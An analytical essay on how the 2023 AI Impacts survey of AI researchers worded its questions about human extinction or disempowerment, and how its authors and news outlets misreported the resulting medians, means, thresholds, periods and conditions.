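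Differences between very small probabilities also barely affect the ordinary mean. If one researcher in a group of ten changes an answer from 1% to 0.001%, that estimate becomes a thousand times smaller, but the mean falls by only a tenth of a point. One alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root for n respondents. It gives such changes much more weight, but a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the others answer. In the ten-person example, replacing the two zeros with 0.1% gives a result of 4.3%, and replacing them with 0.01% gives 2.7%. Whoever does the calculation has to decide what "0%" meant, and the choice between these two values changes the result by more than a third.

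People who reject averaging for extinction should also reject it for the survey's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues made that forecast by fitting a curve to each respondent's probabilities over time and averaging the curves.

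## Naming the outcome and the period

Three of the four questions asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the fourth, on overall impact, mentioned extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A headline about a "5% chance of human extinction" therefore describes a narrower outcome than the questions did. The questions also differed in the period they covered and the assumptions they included.

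### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

Extinction means that no people are left. Disempowerment is less clear because the survey didn't define it. The word "similarly" means that the loss of power has to be about as permanent and severe as extinction. A setback that people could reverse in a few decades wouldn't count. The survey set no such standard for "extremely bad", so respondents had to decide for themselves which outcomes belonged with the one example.

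| Scenario | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People live on, permanently under the control of machines | No | Yes | Probably |
| A dictator uses AI to rule the world permanently | No | Unclear | Probably |
| A war fought with AI kills half of humanity, and societies recover | No | No | Unclear |

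The dictator case could realistically confuse respondents. Elsewhere in the survey, 73% of the people who rated a list of AI-related scenarios thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. A permanent, worldwide version would leave almost everyone powerless, but a human would still be in charge. Two respondents who agree on how likely this is could still give different answers if only one of them counts it as disempowerment "of the human species".

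### Why the survey asked about more than extinction

The 2016 survey had only the "extremely bad" wording. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness in that question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added two questions that named extinction. They also named disempowerment because, according to AI Impacts, the team wanted to cover every scenario that would effectively end humanity, including those with survivors. A question about literal extinction would miss, for example, a scenario in which a few thousand people lived on in permanent captivity.

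Nobody can divide the answers between extinction and disempowerment. A respondent who wrote 10% might put 9% on extinction and 1% on disempowerment, or the reverse. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts listed this among the survey's most serious limitations. It added that some evidence suggests literal extinction makes up only a small part. Some respondents commented on risks other than extinction, and AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues.

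That evidence is weak because AI Impacts gives no count of the comments, and people who choose to write one may not be typical. Someone who mentions another risk may still give a high estimate for extinction. A better test would be to ask a random group of respondents about extinction alone. The survey already compares other wordings by giving them to random groups.

If respondents' answers to the general extinction question are coherent, the median for extinction alone is at most 5% and the mean at most 16.2%. The answers set no lower limit above zero. The overall-impact question, which gives extinction as an example of "extremely bad", has a mean of 9% for that outcome, but this doesn't lower the 16.2% limit because it applies only to a world with HLMI.

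Forecasters can give very different numbers when a question separates extinction from other disasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, exchanged arguments over several months. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
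|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament counted the second outcome as extinction. The experts' median estimate for extinction was about a quarter of their median for mass death, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. These proportions can't be applied to the 2023 survey, because permanent disempowerment might not kill anyone. But they are a reason not to assume that people who expect a catastrophe also expect extinction.

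### When the difference matters

AI Impacts points out that the difference between extinction and comparable outcomes is unimportant for many purposes. A government deciding whether to fund research on keeping AI under human control would want to prevent both. But the difference is crucial for other decisions. A remote shelter that let a few thousand people outlive a pandemic could prevent extinction, but it would not prevent permanent rule by machines.

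AI Impacts also warns that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". A reader who sees only "extinction" may imagine a virus or a nuclear war, while a respondent may have been thinking of people gradually handing every important decision to machines. The reader could then reject the survey's result for a reason that has little to do with what respondents feared. For example, some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a good argument against literal extinction but not against disempowerment, since machines could control the world without reaching every village.

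Even careful writers can mislead readers by using different terms for the same outcome. In her 2022 post, Grace reported a median of 10% for "x-risk" from loss of control and, in the same sentence, a median of 5% for "human extinction from AI in general". Her footnotes showed that both questions described the outcome in the same words. One reader commented that the higher figure had seemed unsurprising at first, because "x-risk", short for existential risk, usually includes more than extinction. The change of term had made it harder to notice that the median was, puzzlingly, higher for loss of control than for AI in general.

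### Comparing risks over different periods

A catastrophe has more chances to happen over a longer period. The probability of an outcome in the next decade and its probability in the next century are therefore answers to different questions.

The simplest way to compare risks over different periods is to assume a constant yearly risk, *r*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the total risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 5% risk over 100 years, *r* is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%.

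| Stated risk | Per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 100 years | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |

A risk of 10% per decade is about 20 times as high per year as a risk of 5% per century, but without the periods it looks only twice as high. Over a century, the 10% risk per decade comes to 65%, not 100%, because humanity faces the risk in each decade only if it has survived the earlier ones.

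This conversion works for a median because it keeps the answers in the same order, but it is only approximate for a mean. If one person answers 0% for the century and another 50%, their mean is 25%, which converts to 2.8% per decade. Converting each answer first gives 0% and 6.7%, with a mean of about 3.3%.

A constant rate is reasonable for asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one year as in the next, but unrealistic for AI, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them, and both change quickly. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. Spreading the 3% evenly would put about 0.3% before the end of 2030, roughly 15 times their forecast. Their figures imply an average risk of about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.04% a year after that. The superforecasters' medians imply a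 yearly risk that rises from 0.0015% before 2050 to 0.007% afterwards. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and only 29 AI experts answered, so the exact rates are unreliable, but both groups clearly expected very little of the danger to come before 2030.

The conversion helps reveal when two figures don't match, but it can't turn the survey's 5% for the next century into a forecast for the next decade. Respondents might have put almost none of that 5% in the first ten years, or most of it.

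A figure with no time limit can't be converted to one for a set period. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time might place all of the risk in the next 20 years or spread it over millennia, so the figure is only an upper limit for shorter periods. This makes the survey's results hard to compare with the estimates that well-known researchers give in interviews. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several of these after the survey's mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years, including 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It then cautions that many experts give no period and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. A higher number on such a list may reflect a longer period or a broader outcome rather than greater worry.

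The overall-impact question asked about the impact of HLMI on humanity "in the long run", so its period effectively starts when HLMI arrives. Suppose a researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2150, sees a 10% chance that it will then wipe out humanity, and thinks weaker AI poses no such danger. That researcher should answer 10% on both the overall-impact question and the general extinction question, but 0% on the 100-year question, which covers only the years up to 2123. "In the long run" also prompts respondents to weigh a disaster against whatever follows it, so a terrible decade followed by centuries of prosperity might count as good on balance.

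### Assuming that HLMI exists

Only the overall-impact question asked for a conditional probability, which is the chance of an outcome if something else is true. On the three extinction questions, respondents had to allow for the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 1% chance of catastrophe from weaker AI if it doesn't. The researcher's unconditional probability of catastrophe is 40% of 10% plus 60% of 1%, or 4.6%. A report that quoted the 10% without its condition would more than double the researcher's estimate of the risk.

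Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that, after the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. But part of these increases may come from a change in the question. The later version, as quoted, covered human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1% in the main tournament.

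The gap between estimates can be even larger when both the condition and the period change. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Joseph Carlsmith reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a chance of about 2.4% that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2200. A writer could correctly quote 1%, 2.4% or 6% from the same group by stating the period and condition for each.

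The published results don't allow a similar calculation for the 2023 survey. It would require multiplying the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes by the chance that HLMI *ever* arrives, but the survey asked about arrival by particular dates. Those forecasts also assumed that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The correction may be small, since a group that gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 probably contains few people who think it will never arrive.

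Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some of them told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. His criticism is fair for the overall-impact results, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, where a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could answer 0%.

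Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey and later regretted it, complained that it left the mechanism, the AI's capabilities and the date unclear. He is right about the general extinction question, which specifies none of the three. The other questions each partly specify one: the overall-impact question defines the AI's capabilities, the loss-of-control question gives a broad cause, and the 100-year question sets a deadline.

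Reporting the condition takes only a few extra words. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the 38% share with its 10% threshold, quotes the "extremely bad" label in full, and adds that the answers were "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". The only important detail it omits is that the question asked about the long run.

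## How the authors summarised the results

Reporters who covered the survey on 4 January 2024 could work from four short texts without reading the whole preprint: its abstract, a press release from AI Impacts, and the summaries AI Impacts posted on its blog and on the social network X. AI Impacts had issued the press release under embargo, so journalists could read it early if they agreed not to publish before a set time.

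| Text | Question | Statistic | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | All four, without saying so | Share giving at least 10% | "Outcomes as bad as human extinction" | None |
| Press release | Unnamed in the headline; the mean matches the general extinction question | Median in the headline, mean in the text | "Human extinction" in the headline, with disempowerment added in the second paragraph | None in the headline |
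| Blog post | All four, briefly described | Median, and share giving "10% or more" | "Human extinction or similar" | None |
| Post on X | All four, mentioned only as "four questions" | Median, and share giving "over 10%" | "Human extinction or similar" | None |

These texts omitted the time period, but any of them could have reported a 5% chance "within 100 years". AI Impacts had added the 100-year question in 2023, and the median answer was also 5%.

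### The abstract

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues reported as their main figure that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They gave no median or mean for catastrophic outcomes there. They stated the threshold correctly in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they wrote "greater than" instead of "at least".

The low end of the range, 37.8%, comes from the overall-impact question and the high end, 51.4%, from the loss-of-control question, so the range is not a margin of error, though it looks like one. The standard errors of the two figures are only about 0.9 and 1.9 percentage points, so most of the 13.6-point gap comes from differences between the questions. Grace and colleagues did not indicate in the abstract that there was more than one question, but they added the words "Depending on how we asked" in the 2025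 journal abstract.

At the top of the range, 51.4% of a group answered 10% or more, so that group's median must be at least 10%. At the bottom, only 37.8% did, so the median there must be below 10%. A reporter with both the abstract and the press release could therefore have worked out that the 5% in the release's headline was not the median for every question.

The abstract's other figure on extreme risk is harder to use because it covers only the 68.3% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and they made up about a third of all respondents (48% of 68.3%). Among everyone who answered the question, 57.8% gave at least 5%, including nearly eight in ten of those who did not think good outcomes more likely. The abstract omits the 57.8%, so a reader who took 48% as the figure for all researchers would be almost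 ten points too low. The abstract's next sentence uses a 10% threshold and covers all respondents, which makes the two sets of figures easy to confuse.

The figure about optimists shows that hope and worry often went together. Grace and colleagues paired it with one about pessimists, 59% of whom gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. On its results page, AI Impacts lists a mean of 23% for extremely good outcomes and 9% for extremely bad ones. The abstract shows that respondents took both possibilities seriously, but the release's headline mentions only one of them.

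The abstract also left out the 15% response rate. After AI Impacts reposted its blog summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly complained that the rate first appeared around page 20 of the preprint. She wrote that authors in her field normally give it at the start, and that some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%.

Another commenter replied that the likely bias was modest, and guessed that a reported 40% of concerned researchers "might really be 30% or 50%". If people who gave at least 10% were one and a half times as likely as others to take the survey, a measured 40% would correspond to about 31% of the field. It would correspond to 50% if they were two-thirds as likely. Nobody knows the real ratio, but either of these would change the figure far more than rounding off the decimals in "37.8% to 51.4%" would.

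### The press release

AI Impacts headed its release "Median AI expert says 5% chance of human extinction". It could have chosen a more alarming number, such as the 10% median for loss of control or the 16.2% mean for the general extinction question. The 5% figure was well supported, since it was the median for three of the four questions.

The outcome named in the headline was less carefully chosen. None of the four questions was about extinction alone, so 5% is at most an upper limit on the median for extinction. The second paragraph mentions disempowerment, but many people read only the headline, and reporters often adapt it for their own headlines.

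The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is too long for a readable press release headline, but "or similar" would have added only two words. AI Impacts used that shorter phrase on X, in a post of about 230 characters that also included a second statistic and the number of questions.

The preprint, like the release, shortened the wording. Grace and colleagues headed the section on these results "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioned the table of answers as estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction". The table prints each question in full, so a reader can see that the caption is too narrow. Their closing summary makes the opposite mistake by attributing the wording about extinction or disempowerment to all four questions, although the overall-impact question did not mention disempowerment.

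In its 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts acknowledged that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind. It didn't mention that its own headline had done this. For the next survey, it avoided the problem by choosing a title with no extinction figure, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

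"Median AI expert" is a fair description if "expert" means someone who publishes AI research, but some readers will take it to mean an expert on the risk. The preprint warns that respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. "AI researcher" would have been just as short and harder to misread. The word "median" was useful because it identified the statistic, though not all reporters kept it. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI* (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate".

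The release also gave the mean, nearly one in six, and compared it to Russian roulette. Including the mean was a good decision, because the median alone would not have shown reporters that a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The comparison is numerically accurate, since a six-chambered revolver with one bullet gives a 16.7% chance of death, but it suggests too much in other respects. Anyone can work out the odds in Russian roulette by counting the chambers, whereas the 16.2% is an average of guesses that ranged widely. Pulling the trigger also determines the outcome immediately, while the question had no time limit. The comparison fits only one of the four questions, since the others had different means.

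Grace was more careful in a comment to the press. The AI news site DailyAI quoted her as saying that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity". The survey supports this claim well, although "destroys humanity" describes the outcome loosely. At least half of the respondents to each question gave a probability of 5% or more, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance hardly considers it strongly implausible. The claim is about how many researchers take the possibility seriously, so it can be true even if their estimates are inaccurate.

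### The blog post and the post on X

Of the four texts, the blog post gave reporters the most complete summary. AI Impacts wrote that median respondents put "5% or more" on extinction or similar, which described the outcome with about the right breadth, and that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more. It then explained that the results combined a question on how good or bad the future would be overall with three that asked about extinction more directly.

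The summary still gave no mean, and its description of the overall-impact question left out the assumption that HLMI would exist. "A third" was also a loose description of 38%, which is closer to two-fifths. The phrase "or similar" omitted the condition that the outcome be about as permanent and severe as extinction.

AI Impacts condensed the same summary in its post on X, which DailyAI reproduced, and introduced an error. It wrote that about a third to a half "give over 10%", but those shares include everyone who answered exactly 10%. The preprint contains the same error, and in both cases the true share above 10% could be much lower. Reporters who relied on the post alone would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, though the blog and the abstract give a different threshold for the same result.

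AI Impacts added in the post that it often asks about a topic in several ways for robustness, and "here we get consistent answers". The preprint called them "mostly consistent", and even that overstates the agreement, because one median is twice the others. The answers agree in one important respect, since at least half of the respondents to every question gave 5% or more, but they differ too much for a reader to treat the questions as interchangeable.

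### The 10% median for loss of control

The abstract, the blog post and the post on X omitted the 10% median for loss of control, and the release's headline gave only the 5% median. The preprint included the 10% figure in its table of results and in a sentence that described the medians as "5% or 10%".

There is a reasonable case for leaving the higher figure out of a short summary. Only 661 people, about a quarter of the respondents, answered that question, and the median is still 5% when AI Impacts pools the answers to all three extinction questions. The general extinction question also covers every cause, so it is the natural choice for a single figure. Leaving out the higher figure made the summaries less alarming, which counts against the suspicion that AI Impacts always picks the most frightening result.

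But the omission hid the fact that the narrower question had a higher median than the general one, which is the clearest sign that the wording affected the answers. Grace had reported both medians in a single sentence when she announced the 2022 results, so she knew about the pattern and had already fitted it into a summary.

The phrase "5% or more", which AI Impacts used on the blog and on X, is correct for all four medians, but it omits the fact that one of them was 10%, and some readers may take "or more" as a cautious way of writing 5%. The preprint's "5% or 10%" is just as short and far more informative. One reader's summary, posted under the Effective Altruism Forum version, similarly gave the median as "5-10%", although it wrongly applied the assumption that HLMI exists to all of the questions. In its 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts included the missing result in parentheses, writing "one question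 got 10%".

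## What news reports printed in January 2024

AI Impacts put the 5% median in the headline of its press release, and many journalists did the same. Grace lists nine news reports about the 2023 survey on *Media*, a page on her website. Five have the 5% figure in their headlines, one mentions extinction without a number, and three are about other results. Only about half of her list fits Scientific American's later description of the early January headlines as all being "variations on one theme", the 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

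The reports discussed below are only a selection, so they show which choices and mistakes journalists made but not how common each one was.

### What the headlines led with

The British magazine New Scientist ran the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". Semafor's headline was similar, "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity". Gizmodo wrote that there is a 5% chance AI "will" cause extinction, which sounds more alarming than Semafor's "could" but is closer to the survey, because AI Impacts asked how likely it was that the outcome would happen, not that it could.

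All three headlines make 5% sound like an estimate that researchers agreed on, when it was the median of a very wide range of answers. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance" would have been about as short and would have made clear that the figure describes individual opinions.

Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) presents the same number as reassuring. It adds that most AI researchers don't think such dramatic outcomes are very likely, which the 5% median supports. The word "only" is harder to defend, because whether 5% is small depends on how bad the outcome would be. If the outcome were the death of all eight billion people, a 5% chance would have the same expected death toll as the certain death of 400 million.

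Later in the month, IT Brew opened its report with "Phew" and also used the word "only". It then asked whether 5% was good or bad, and Grace answered that it was "totally bad news".

Two outlets included the words "or greater" or "at least", which the others had dropped. The Washington Examiner's headline was *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), and the headline from FOX 9, a Minnesota television station, was *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024). "At least" is correct as a description of individual answers, since most respondents gave 5% or more, but it is less accurate as a description of the group's estimate, because the median was 5%. The Washington Examiner made this clear in its text by attributing the "5% or greater" to a majority of respondents.

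Other headlines mentioned the risk without a number, including The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* and BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*. Felton's (2024) headline for the popular science site IFLScience, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, is vague, but the survey supports it well, since at least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above zero.

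Tech Xplore led with the shares of respondents who answered at least 10% and a joke about everyone dying. Someone who read both that report and Business Insider's might not have realized they were about the same answers.

The neutral headlines were mostly about other parts of the survey. VentureBeat led with a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years, loosely paraphrasing the forecast for 2047. Vox focused on disagreement with "Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created", as did the AI news site The Decoder with *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. Disagreement suits a headline about this survey because it was one of the clearest results and a single percentage can't show it.

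Creative Collaboration's *Survey* (2024), on a technology blog, leads with how much researchers' forecasts had sped up and gives no extinction figure. It estimates the number of "hardcore doomers" from a question about the pace of progress. AI Impacts had asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Creative Collaboration treated the 4.8% who chose "much slower" as the doomers, while 15.6% chose "much faster".

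That question is a poor measure of fear. A researcher might see a high risk of extinction but think that a moderate slowdown would be enough, or that slowing down wouldn't help. About one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 25%, roughly twice the share who wanted much slower progress. In total, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster progress, a much smaller gap than the one between "much slower" and "much faster".

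### Twelve reports compared with the paper

| Report | Headline | Extinction figure in the text | Source of the figure | Outcome named | Period named | Matches the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | "5% or greater risk" | Most gave 5% or more | Overall impact, threshold share | Extinction-level event | None | Yes |
| Business Insider | "Only a 5% chance" | Almost 58% said about 5% | Overall impact, threshold share | Extinction or other extremely bad outcomes | None | No, "at least" is missing |
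| FOX 9 | "At least a 5% chance" | Almost 58% said 5% | Overall impact, threshold share | Extinction "and other AI related outcomes" | None | No, "at least" is missing |
| Semafor | 5% chance | A majority said 5% | Overall impact, threshold share | Existential threat | None | No, "at least" is missing |
| BroBible | Chances of extinction | Over 1,500 people said 5% | Apparently overall impact, threshold share | Extinction | None | No, "at least" is missing |
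| The Independent | Chance of extinction | 48% said 5% | Overall impact, share of net optimists | Extinction or other extremely bad outcomes | None | No, wrong group and no "at least" |
| Gizmodo | 5% chance | 5% | A 5% median, but not the one for loss of control | Uncontrollable AI wipes out humanity | None | No, wrong cause |
| Felton | "A chance" | Mean of 5% | General extinction and 100-year, medians | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years, for one figure | No, wrong statistic |
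| IT Brew | Risks besides extinction | Average of 5% | General extinction, median | Extinction | None | No, wrong statistic |
| The Decoder | A fragmented field | 9% of respondents | Overall impact, mean | Extremely negative effects, including extinction | None | No, a probability became people |
| VentureBeat | Date for human-level AI | At least a 10% chance | Threshold shares | Disempowerment and extinction | None | Partly |
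| Creative Collaboration | Pace of AI | None | None | None | None | No figure to check |

Of these reports, only Felton's gives a time frame for the risk. Several others printed an undated extinction figure near the 2047 forecast for human-level AI, so some readers may have assumed that the figure referred to extinction by 2047.

None of the twelve reports gives the mean of about one in six. This is surprising because AI Impacts' press release included it and compared it to Russian roulette. Most readers therefore got no sign that a minority of researchers had given very high answers. The main exception was VentureBeat, which reported that one in ten researchers gave at least a 25% chance.

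The Washington Examiner also included a condition, reporting a risk of extinction if AI ever becomes more intelligent than humans. That describes HLMI only loosely, but readers can see from it that the figure depends on an assumption about future technology.

### How "at least 5%" became "5%"

The most widely repeated error was to report a likelihood of 5% or more as 5%. Grace and colleagues correctly wrote in their January 2024 paper that 57.8% of respondents considered extremely bad outcomes "a nontrivial possibility", and added in brackets that this meant a likelihood of 5% or more. New Scientist reported that almost 58% saw a 5% chance.

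FOX 9 credited New Scientist for the findings and repeated the mistake, even though its headline included "at least". Business Insider, which quoted Grace's comments to New Scientist, wrote that almost 58% put the threat at "around 5%". DailyAI also reported that almost 58% believed there was a 5% chance.

About two-thirds of the 58% gave at least double the probability that these outlets attributed to them, since 38% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. At most about a fifth of all respondents can have answered exactly 5%. A correct version would be: "Almost 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task."

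DailyAI's article contained enough information for readers to notice the problem. Further down, it correctly reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If another 57.8% had answered 5%, the two groups would total between 96% and 109%, since nobody could give both answers to the same question. The top of that range is impossible for a single question, and the bottom would leave only 4% of researchers below 5%, when the true share on the overall-impact question was 42%.

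Other details suggest that some of these reports drew on New Scientist's text as well as the paper. FOX 9 and DailyAI both round the number of respondents to 2,700 and use songs, a payment site, electrical wiring and mathematics as examples, in that order. DailyAI also quotes Émile Torres, of Case Western Reserve University, on the danger of disinformation to democratic governance. FOX 9 lists "worsening democratic governance" among the concerns shared by at least 70% of respondents, but it isn't one of the five scenarios that reached that level in the survey. FOX 9 seems to have reported an outside commentator's opinion as a survey result.

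FOX 9 also changed the description of the outcome, reporting a 5% chance of "human extinction and other AI related outcomes" and leaving out the words "extremely bad". Taken literally, the phrase includes every effect AI might have, good or bad.

The Washington Examiner took Grace's comments from New Scientist but did not repeat the magazine's mistake. It gave the probability as 5% or greater.

Semafor used the 58% differently, leaving out the probability. After stating that a majority saw a 5% chance, it wrote that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". This implies that the other 42% thought a catastrophe impossible, but people who answered 1% or 2% also thought it could happen. If "could" means any chance above zero, the right figure is at least 64%.

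BroBible wrote that "over 1,500" researchers saw a 5% chance. That number seems to come from the same percentage, since 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the overall-impact question is about 1,563. Converting the percentage to a number of people makes the result sound more impressive but also makes it harder to interpret, because the sentence leaves out the roughly 1,140 people who gave less than 5%. BroBible could have written that about 1,560 of 2,704 researchers gave *at least* a 5% chance.

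VentureBeat avoided the error by keeping the paper's wording and leaving out its probability threshold. It reported that close to 58% of respondents called extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility". This is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers that "nontrivial" meant a chance of 5% or more.

### When a probability became a share of people

The Decoder reported that 9% of respondents "expect extremely negative effects, including the extinction of humanity". The 9% is the mean probability respondents gave that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. It is not the share of respondents who expect such effects.

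The Decoder made the same mistake with the surrounding figures, writing that 52% of respondents expected positive effects and 27% negative ones. The 27% is the sum of two mean probabilities, 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad". A few paragraphs later, The Decoder correctly reported that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. That 68.3% would be hard to reconcile with the 52% if the 52% were also a share of respondents.

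Only about one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. The share who expected such an outcome, meaning they thought it more likely than not, can't be higher than that and is probably much lower.

The Decoder also told readers that existential fears were becoming more moderate. On the overall-impact question, respondents did give extremely bad outcomes less probability than in 2022, but answers to the general extinction question hardly changed.

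Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, did the same with the median, reporting a 5% probability as 5% of researchers. This makes the worried group look tiny, when at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. Decrypt should have written that the median researcher saw a 5% chance.

Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy* makes the same mistake with a forecast about machine abilities. It reports that 10% of those surveyed "fear" machines could surpass people at all tasks within three years, and that 50% see this as likely by 2047. Both numbers are probabilities from the respondents' combined forecast, not shares of respondents. Computerworld's wording suggests that nine in ten researchers had no such concern about the next three years, but a combined probability of 10% could also result if nearly everyone gave a chance of about 10%. Computerworld also added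 the word "fear", although AI Impacts had asked when the technology would be feasible, not how people felt about it. The result should read: "Respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047."

VentureBeat made the opposite mistake near the start of its report, writing that respondents said there was "at least a 10% chance" of AI causing severe disempowerment or even extinction. It reported the probability but left out the share of respondents who gave that answer, which makes 10% look like the view of the whole group. On three of the four questions, most respondents answered less than 10%.

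Later in the same report, VentureBeat wrote that roughly half of all respondents saw a greater than 10% chance. "Roughly half" fits the 51% on the loss-of-control question better than the 41% on the 100-year question, and AI Impacts asked only some respondents each question. VentureBeat took "greater than" from the paper, which should have used "at least". A corrected sentence would read, "Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment."

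Felton quoted the paper's sentence word for word and so repeated its error. Quoting exactly is usually the safest way to report a number, but to catch this error a journalist had to check the sentence against the paper's chart.

### The wrong group, statistic or cause

The Independent reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In the paper's abstract, the 48% refers only to net optimists, the 68.3% of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and the chance is "at least" 5%. The Independent omitted "at least" and reported the 68.3% as a separate finding, so readers couldn't tell that the 48% applied only to that group.

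The figure for all respondents was 57.8%, so the mistake made a majority look like a minority. The 48% figure excludes the people most likely to be worried, those who did not expect good outcomes to be more likely. The sentence could be corrected to either "58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance" or "48% of the participants who were optimistic overall gave at least a 5% chance".

Gizmodo described the optimists correctly but changed the threshold. It wrote that roughly half of them gave a "non-zero possibility" of extinction, when nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. A person who answered 0.1% would also count as giving a non-zero chance, so Gizmodo's wording made the optimists look more confident than they were.

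Felton called the 5% on the general extinction question the "mean prediction" and said that the question with a 100-year limit had the same mean. Both figures are medians, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. The paper's layout may have contributed to the error, because its results table puts the mean and median for each question in the same cell. Changing "mean" to "median" in both places would make his sentence correct.

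A mean of 5% is also very hard to reconcile with another figure Felton quotes, that at least 41.2% of respondents gave a chance greater than 10%. Even if all of them had answered exactly 10%, they would have added 4.1 points to the mean, and everyone else would have had to average about 1.5% to keep it at 5%. Higher answers from the 41.2% would make that required average even lower.

IT Brew's "average estimate of 5%" is a milder version of the same problem. Some people use "average" for any typical value, including the median, but most readers will assume it refers to the mean. "The median estimate was 5%" would have been clear.

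Gizmodo made another mistake by giving 5% as the figure for loss of control, for which the median was 10%. It could have changed the figure to 10%, or kept the 5% and written, "The median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment."

A caption further down in Gizmodo's report is closer to the survey's results. It says that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction through human inability to control AI. The share who did was 51%, which is more than "some" suggests.

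IT Brew stated nothing false, but it too could easily have led readers to think that researchers had given one particular scenario a 5% chance. After reporting the 5%, it asked Grace how extinction might happen, and she described AI systems that acquire resources to pursue their own goals and come into conflict with people. Her example was reasonable, but the general extinction question covered every cause.

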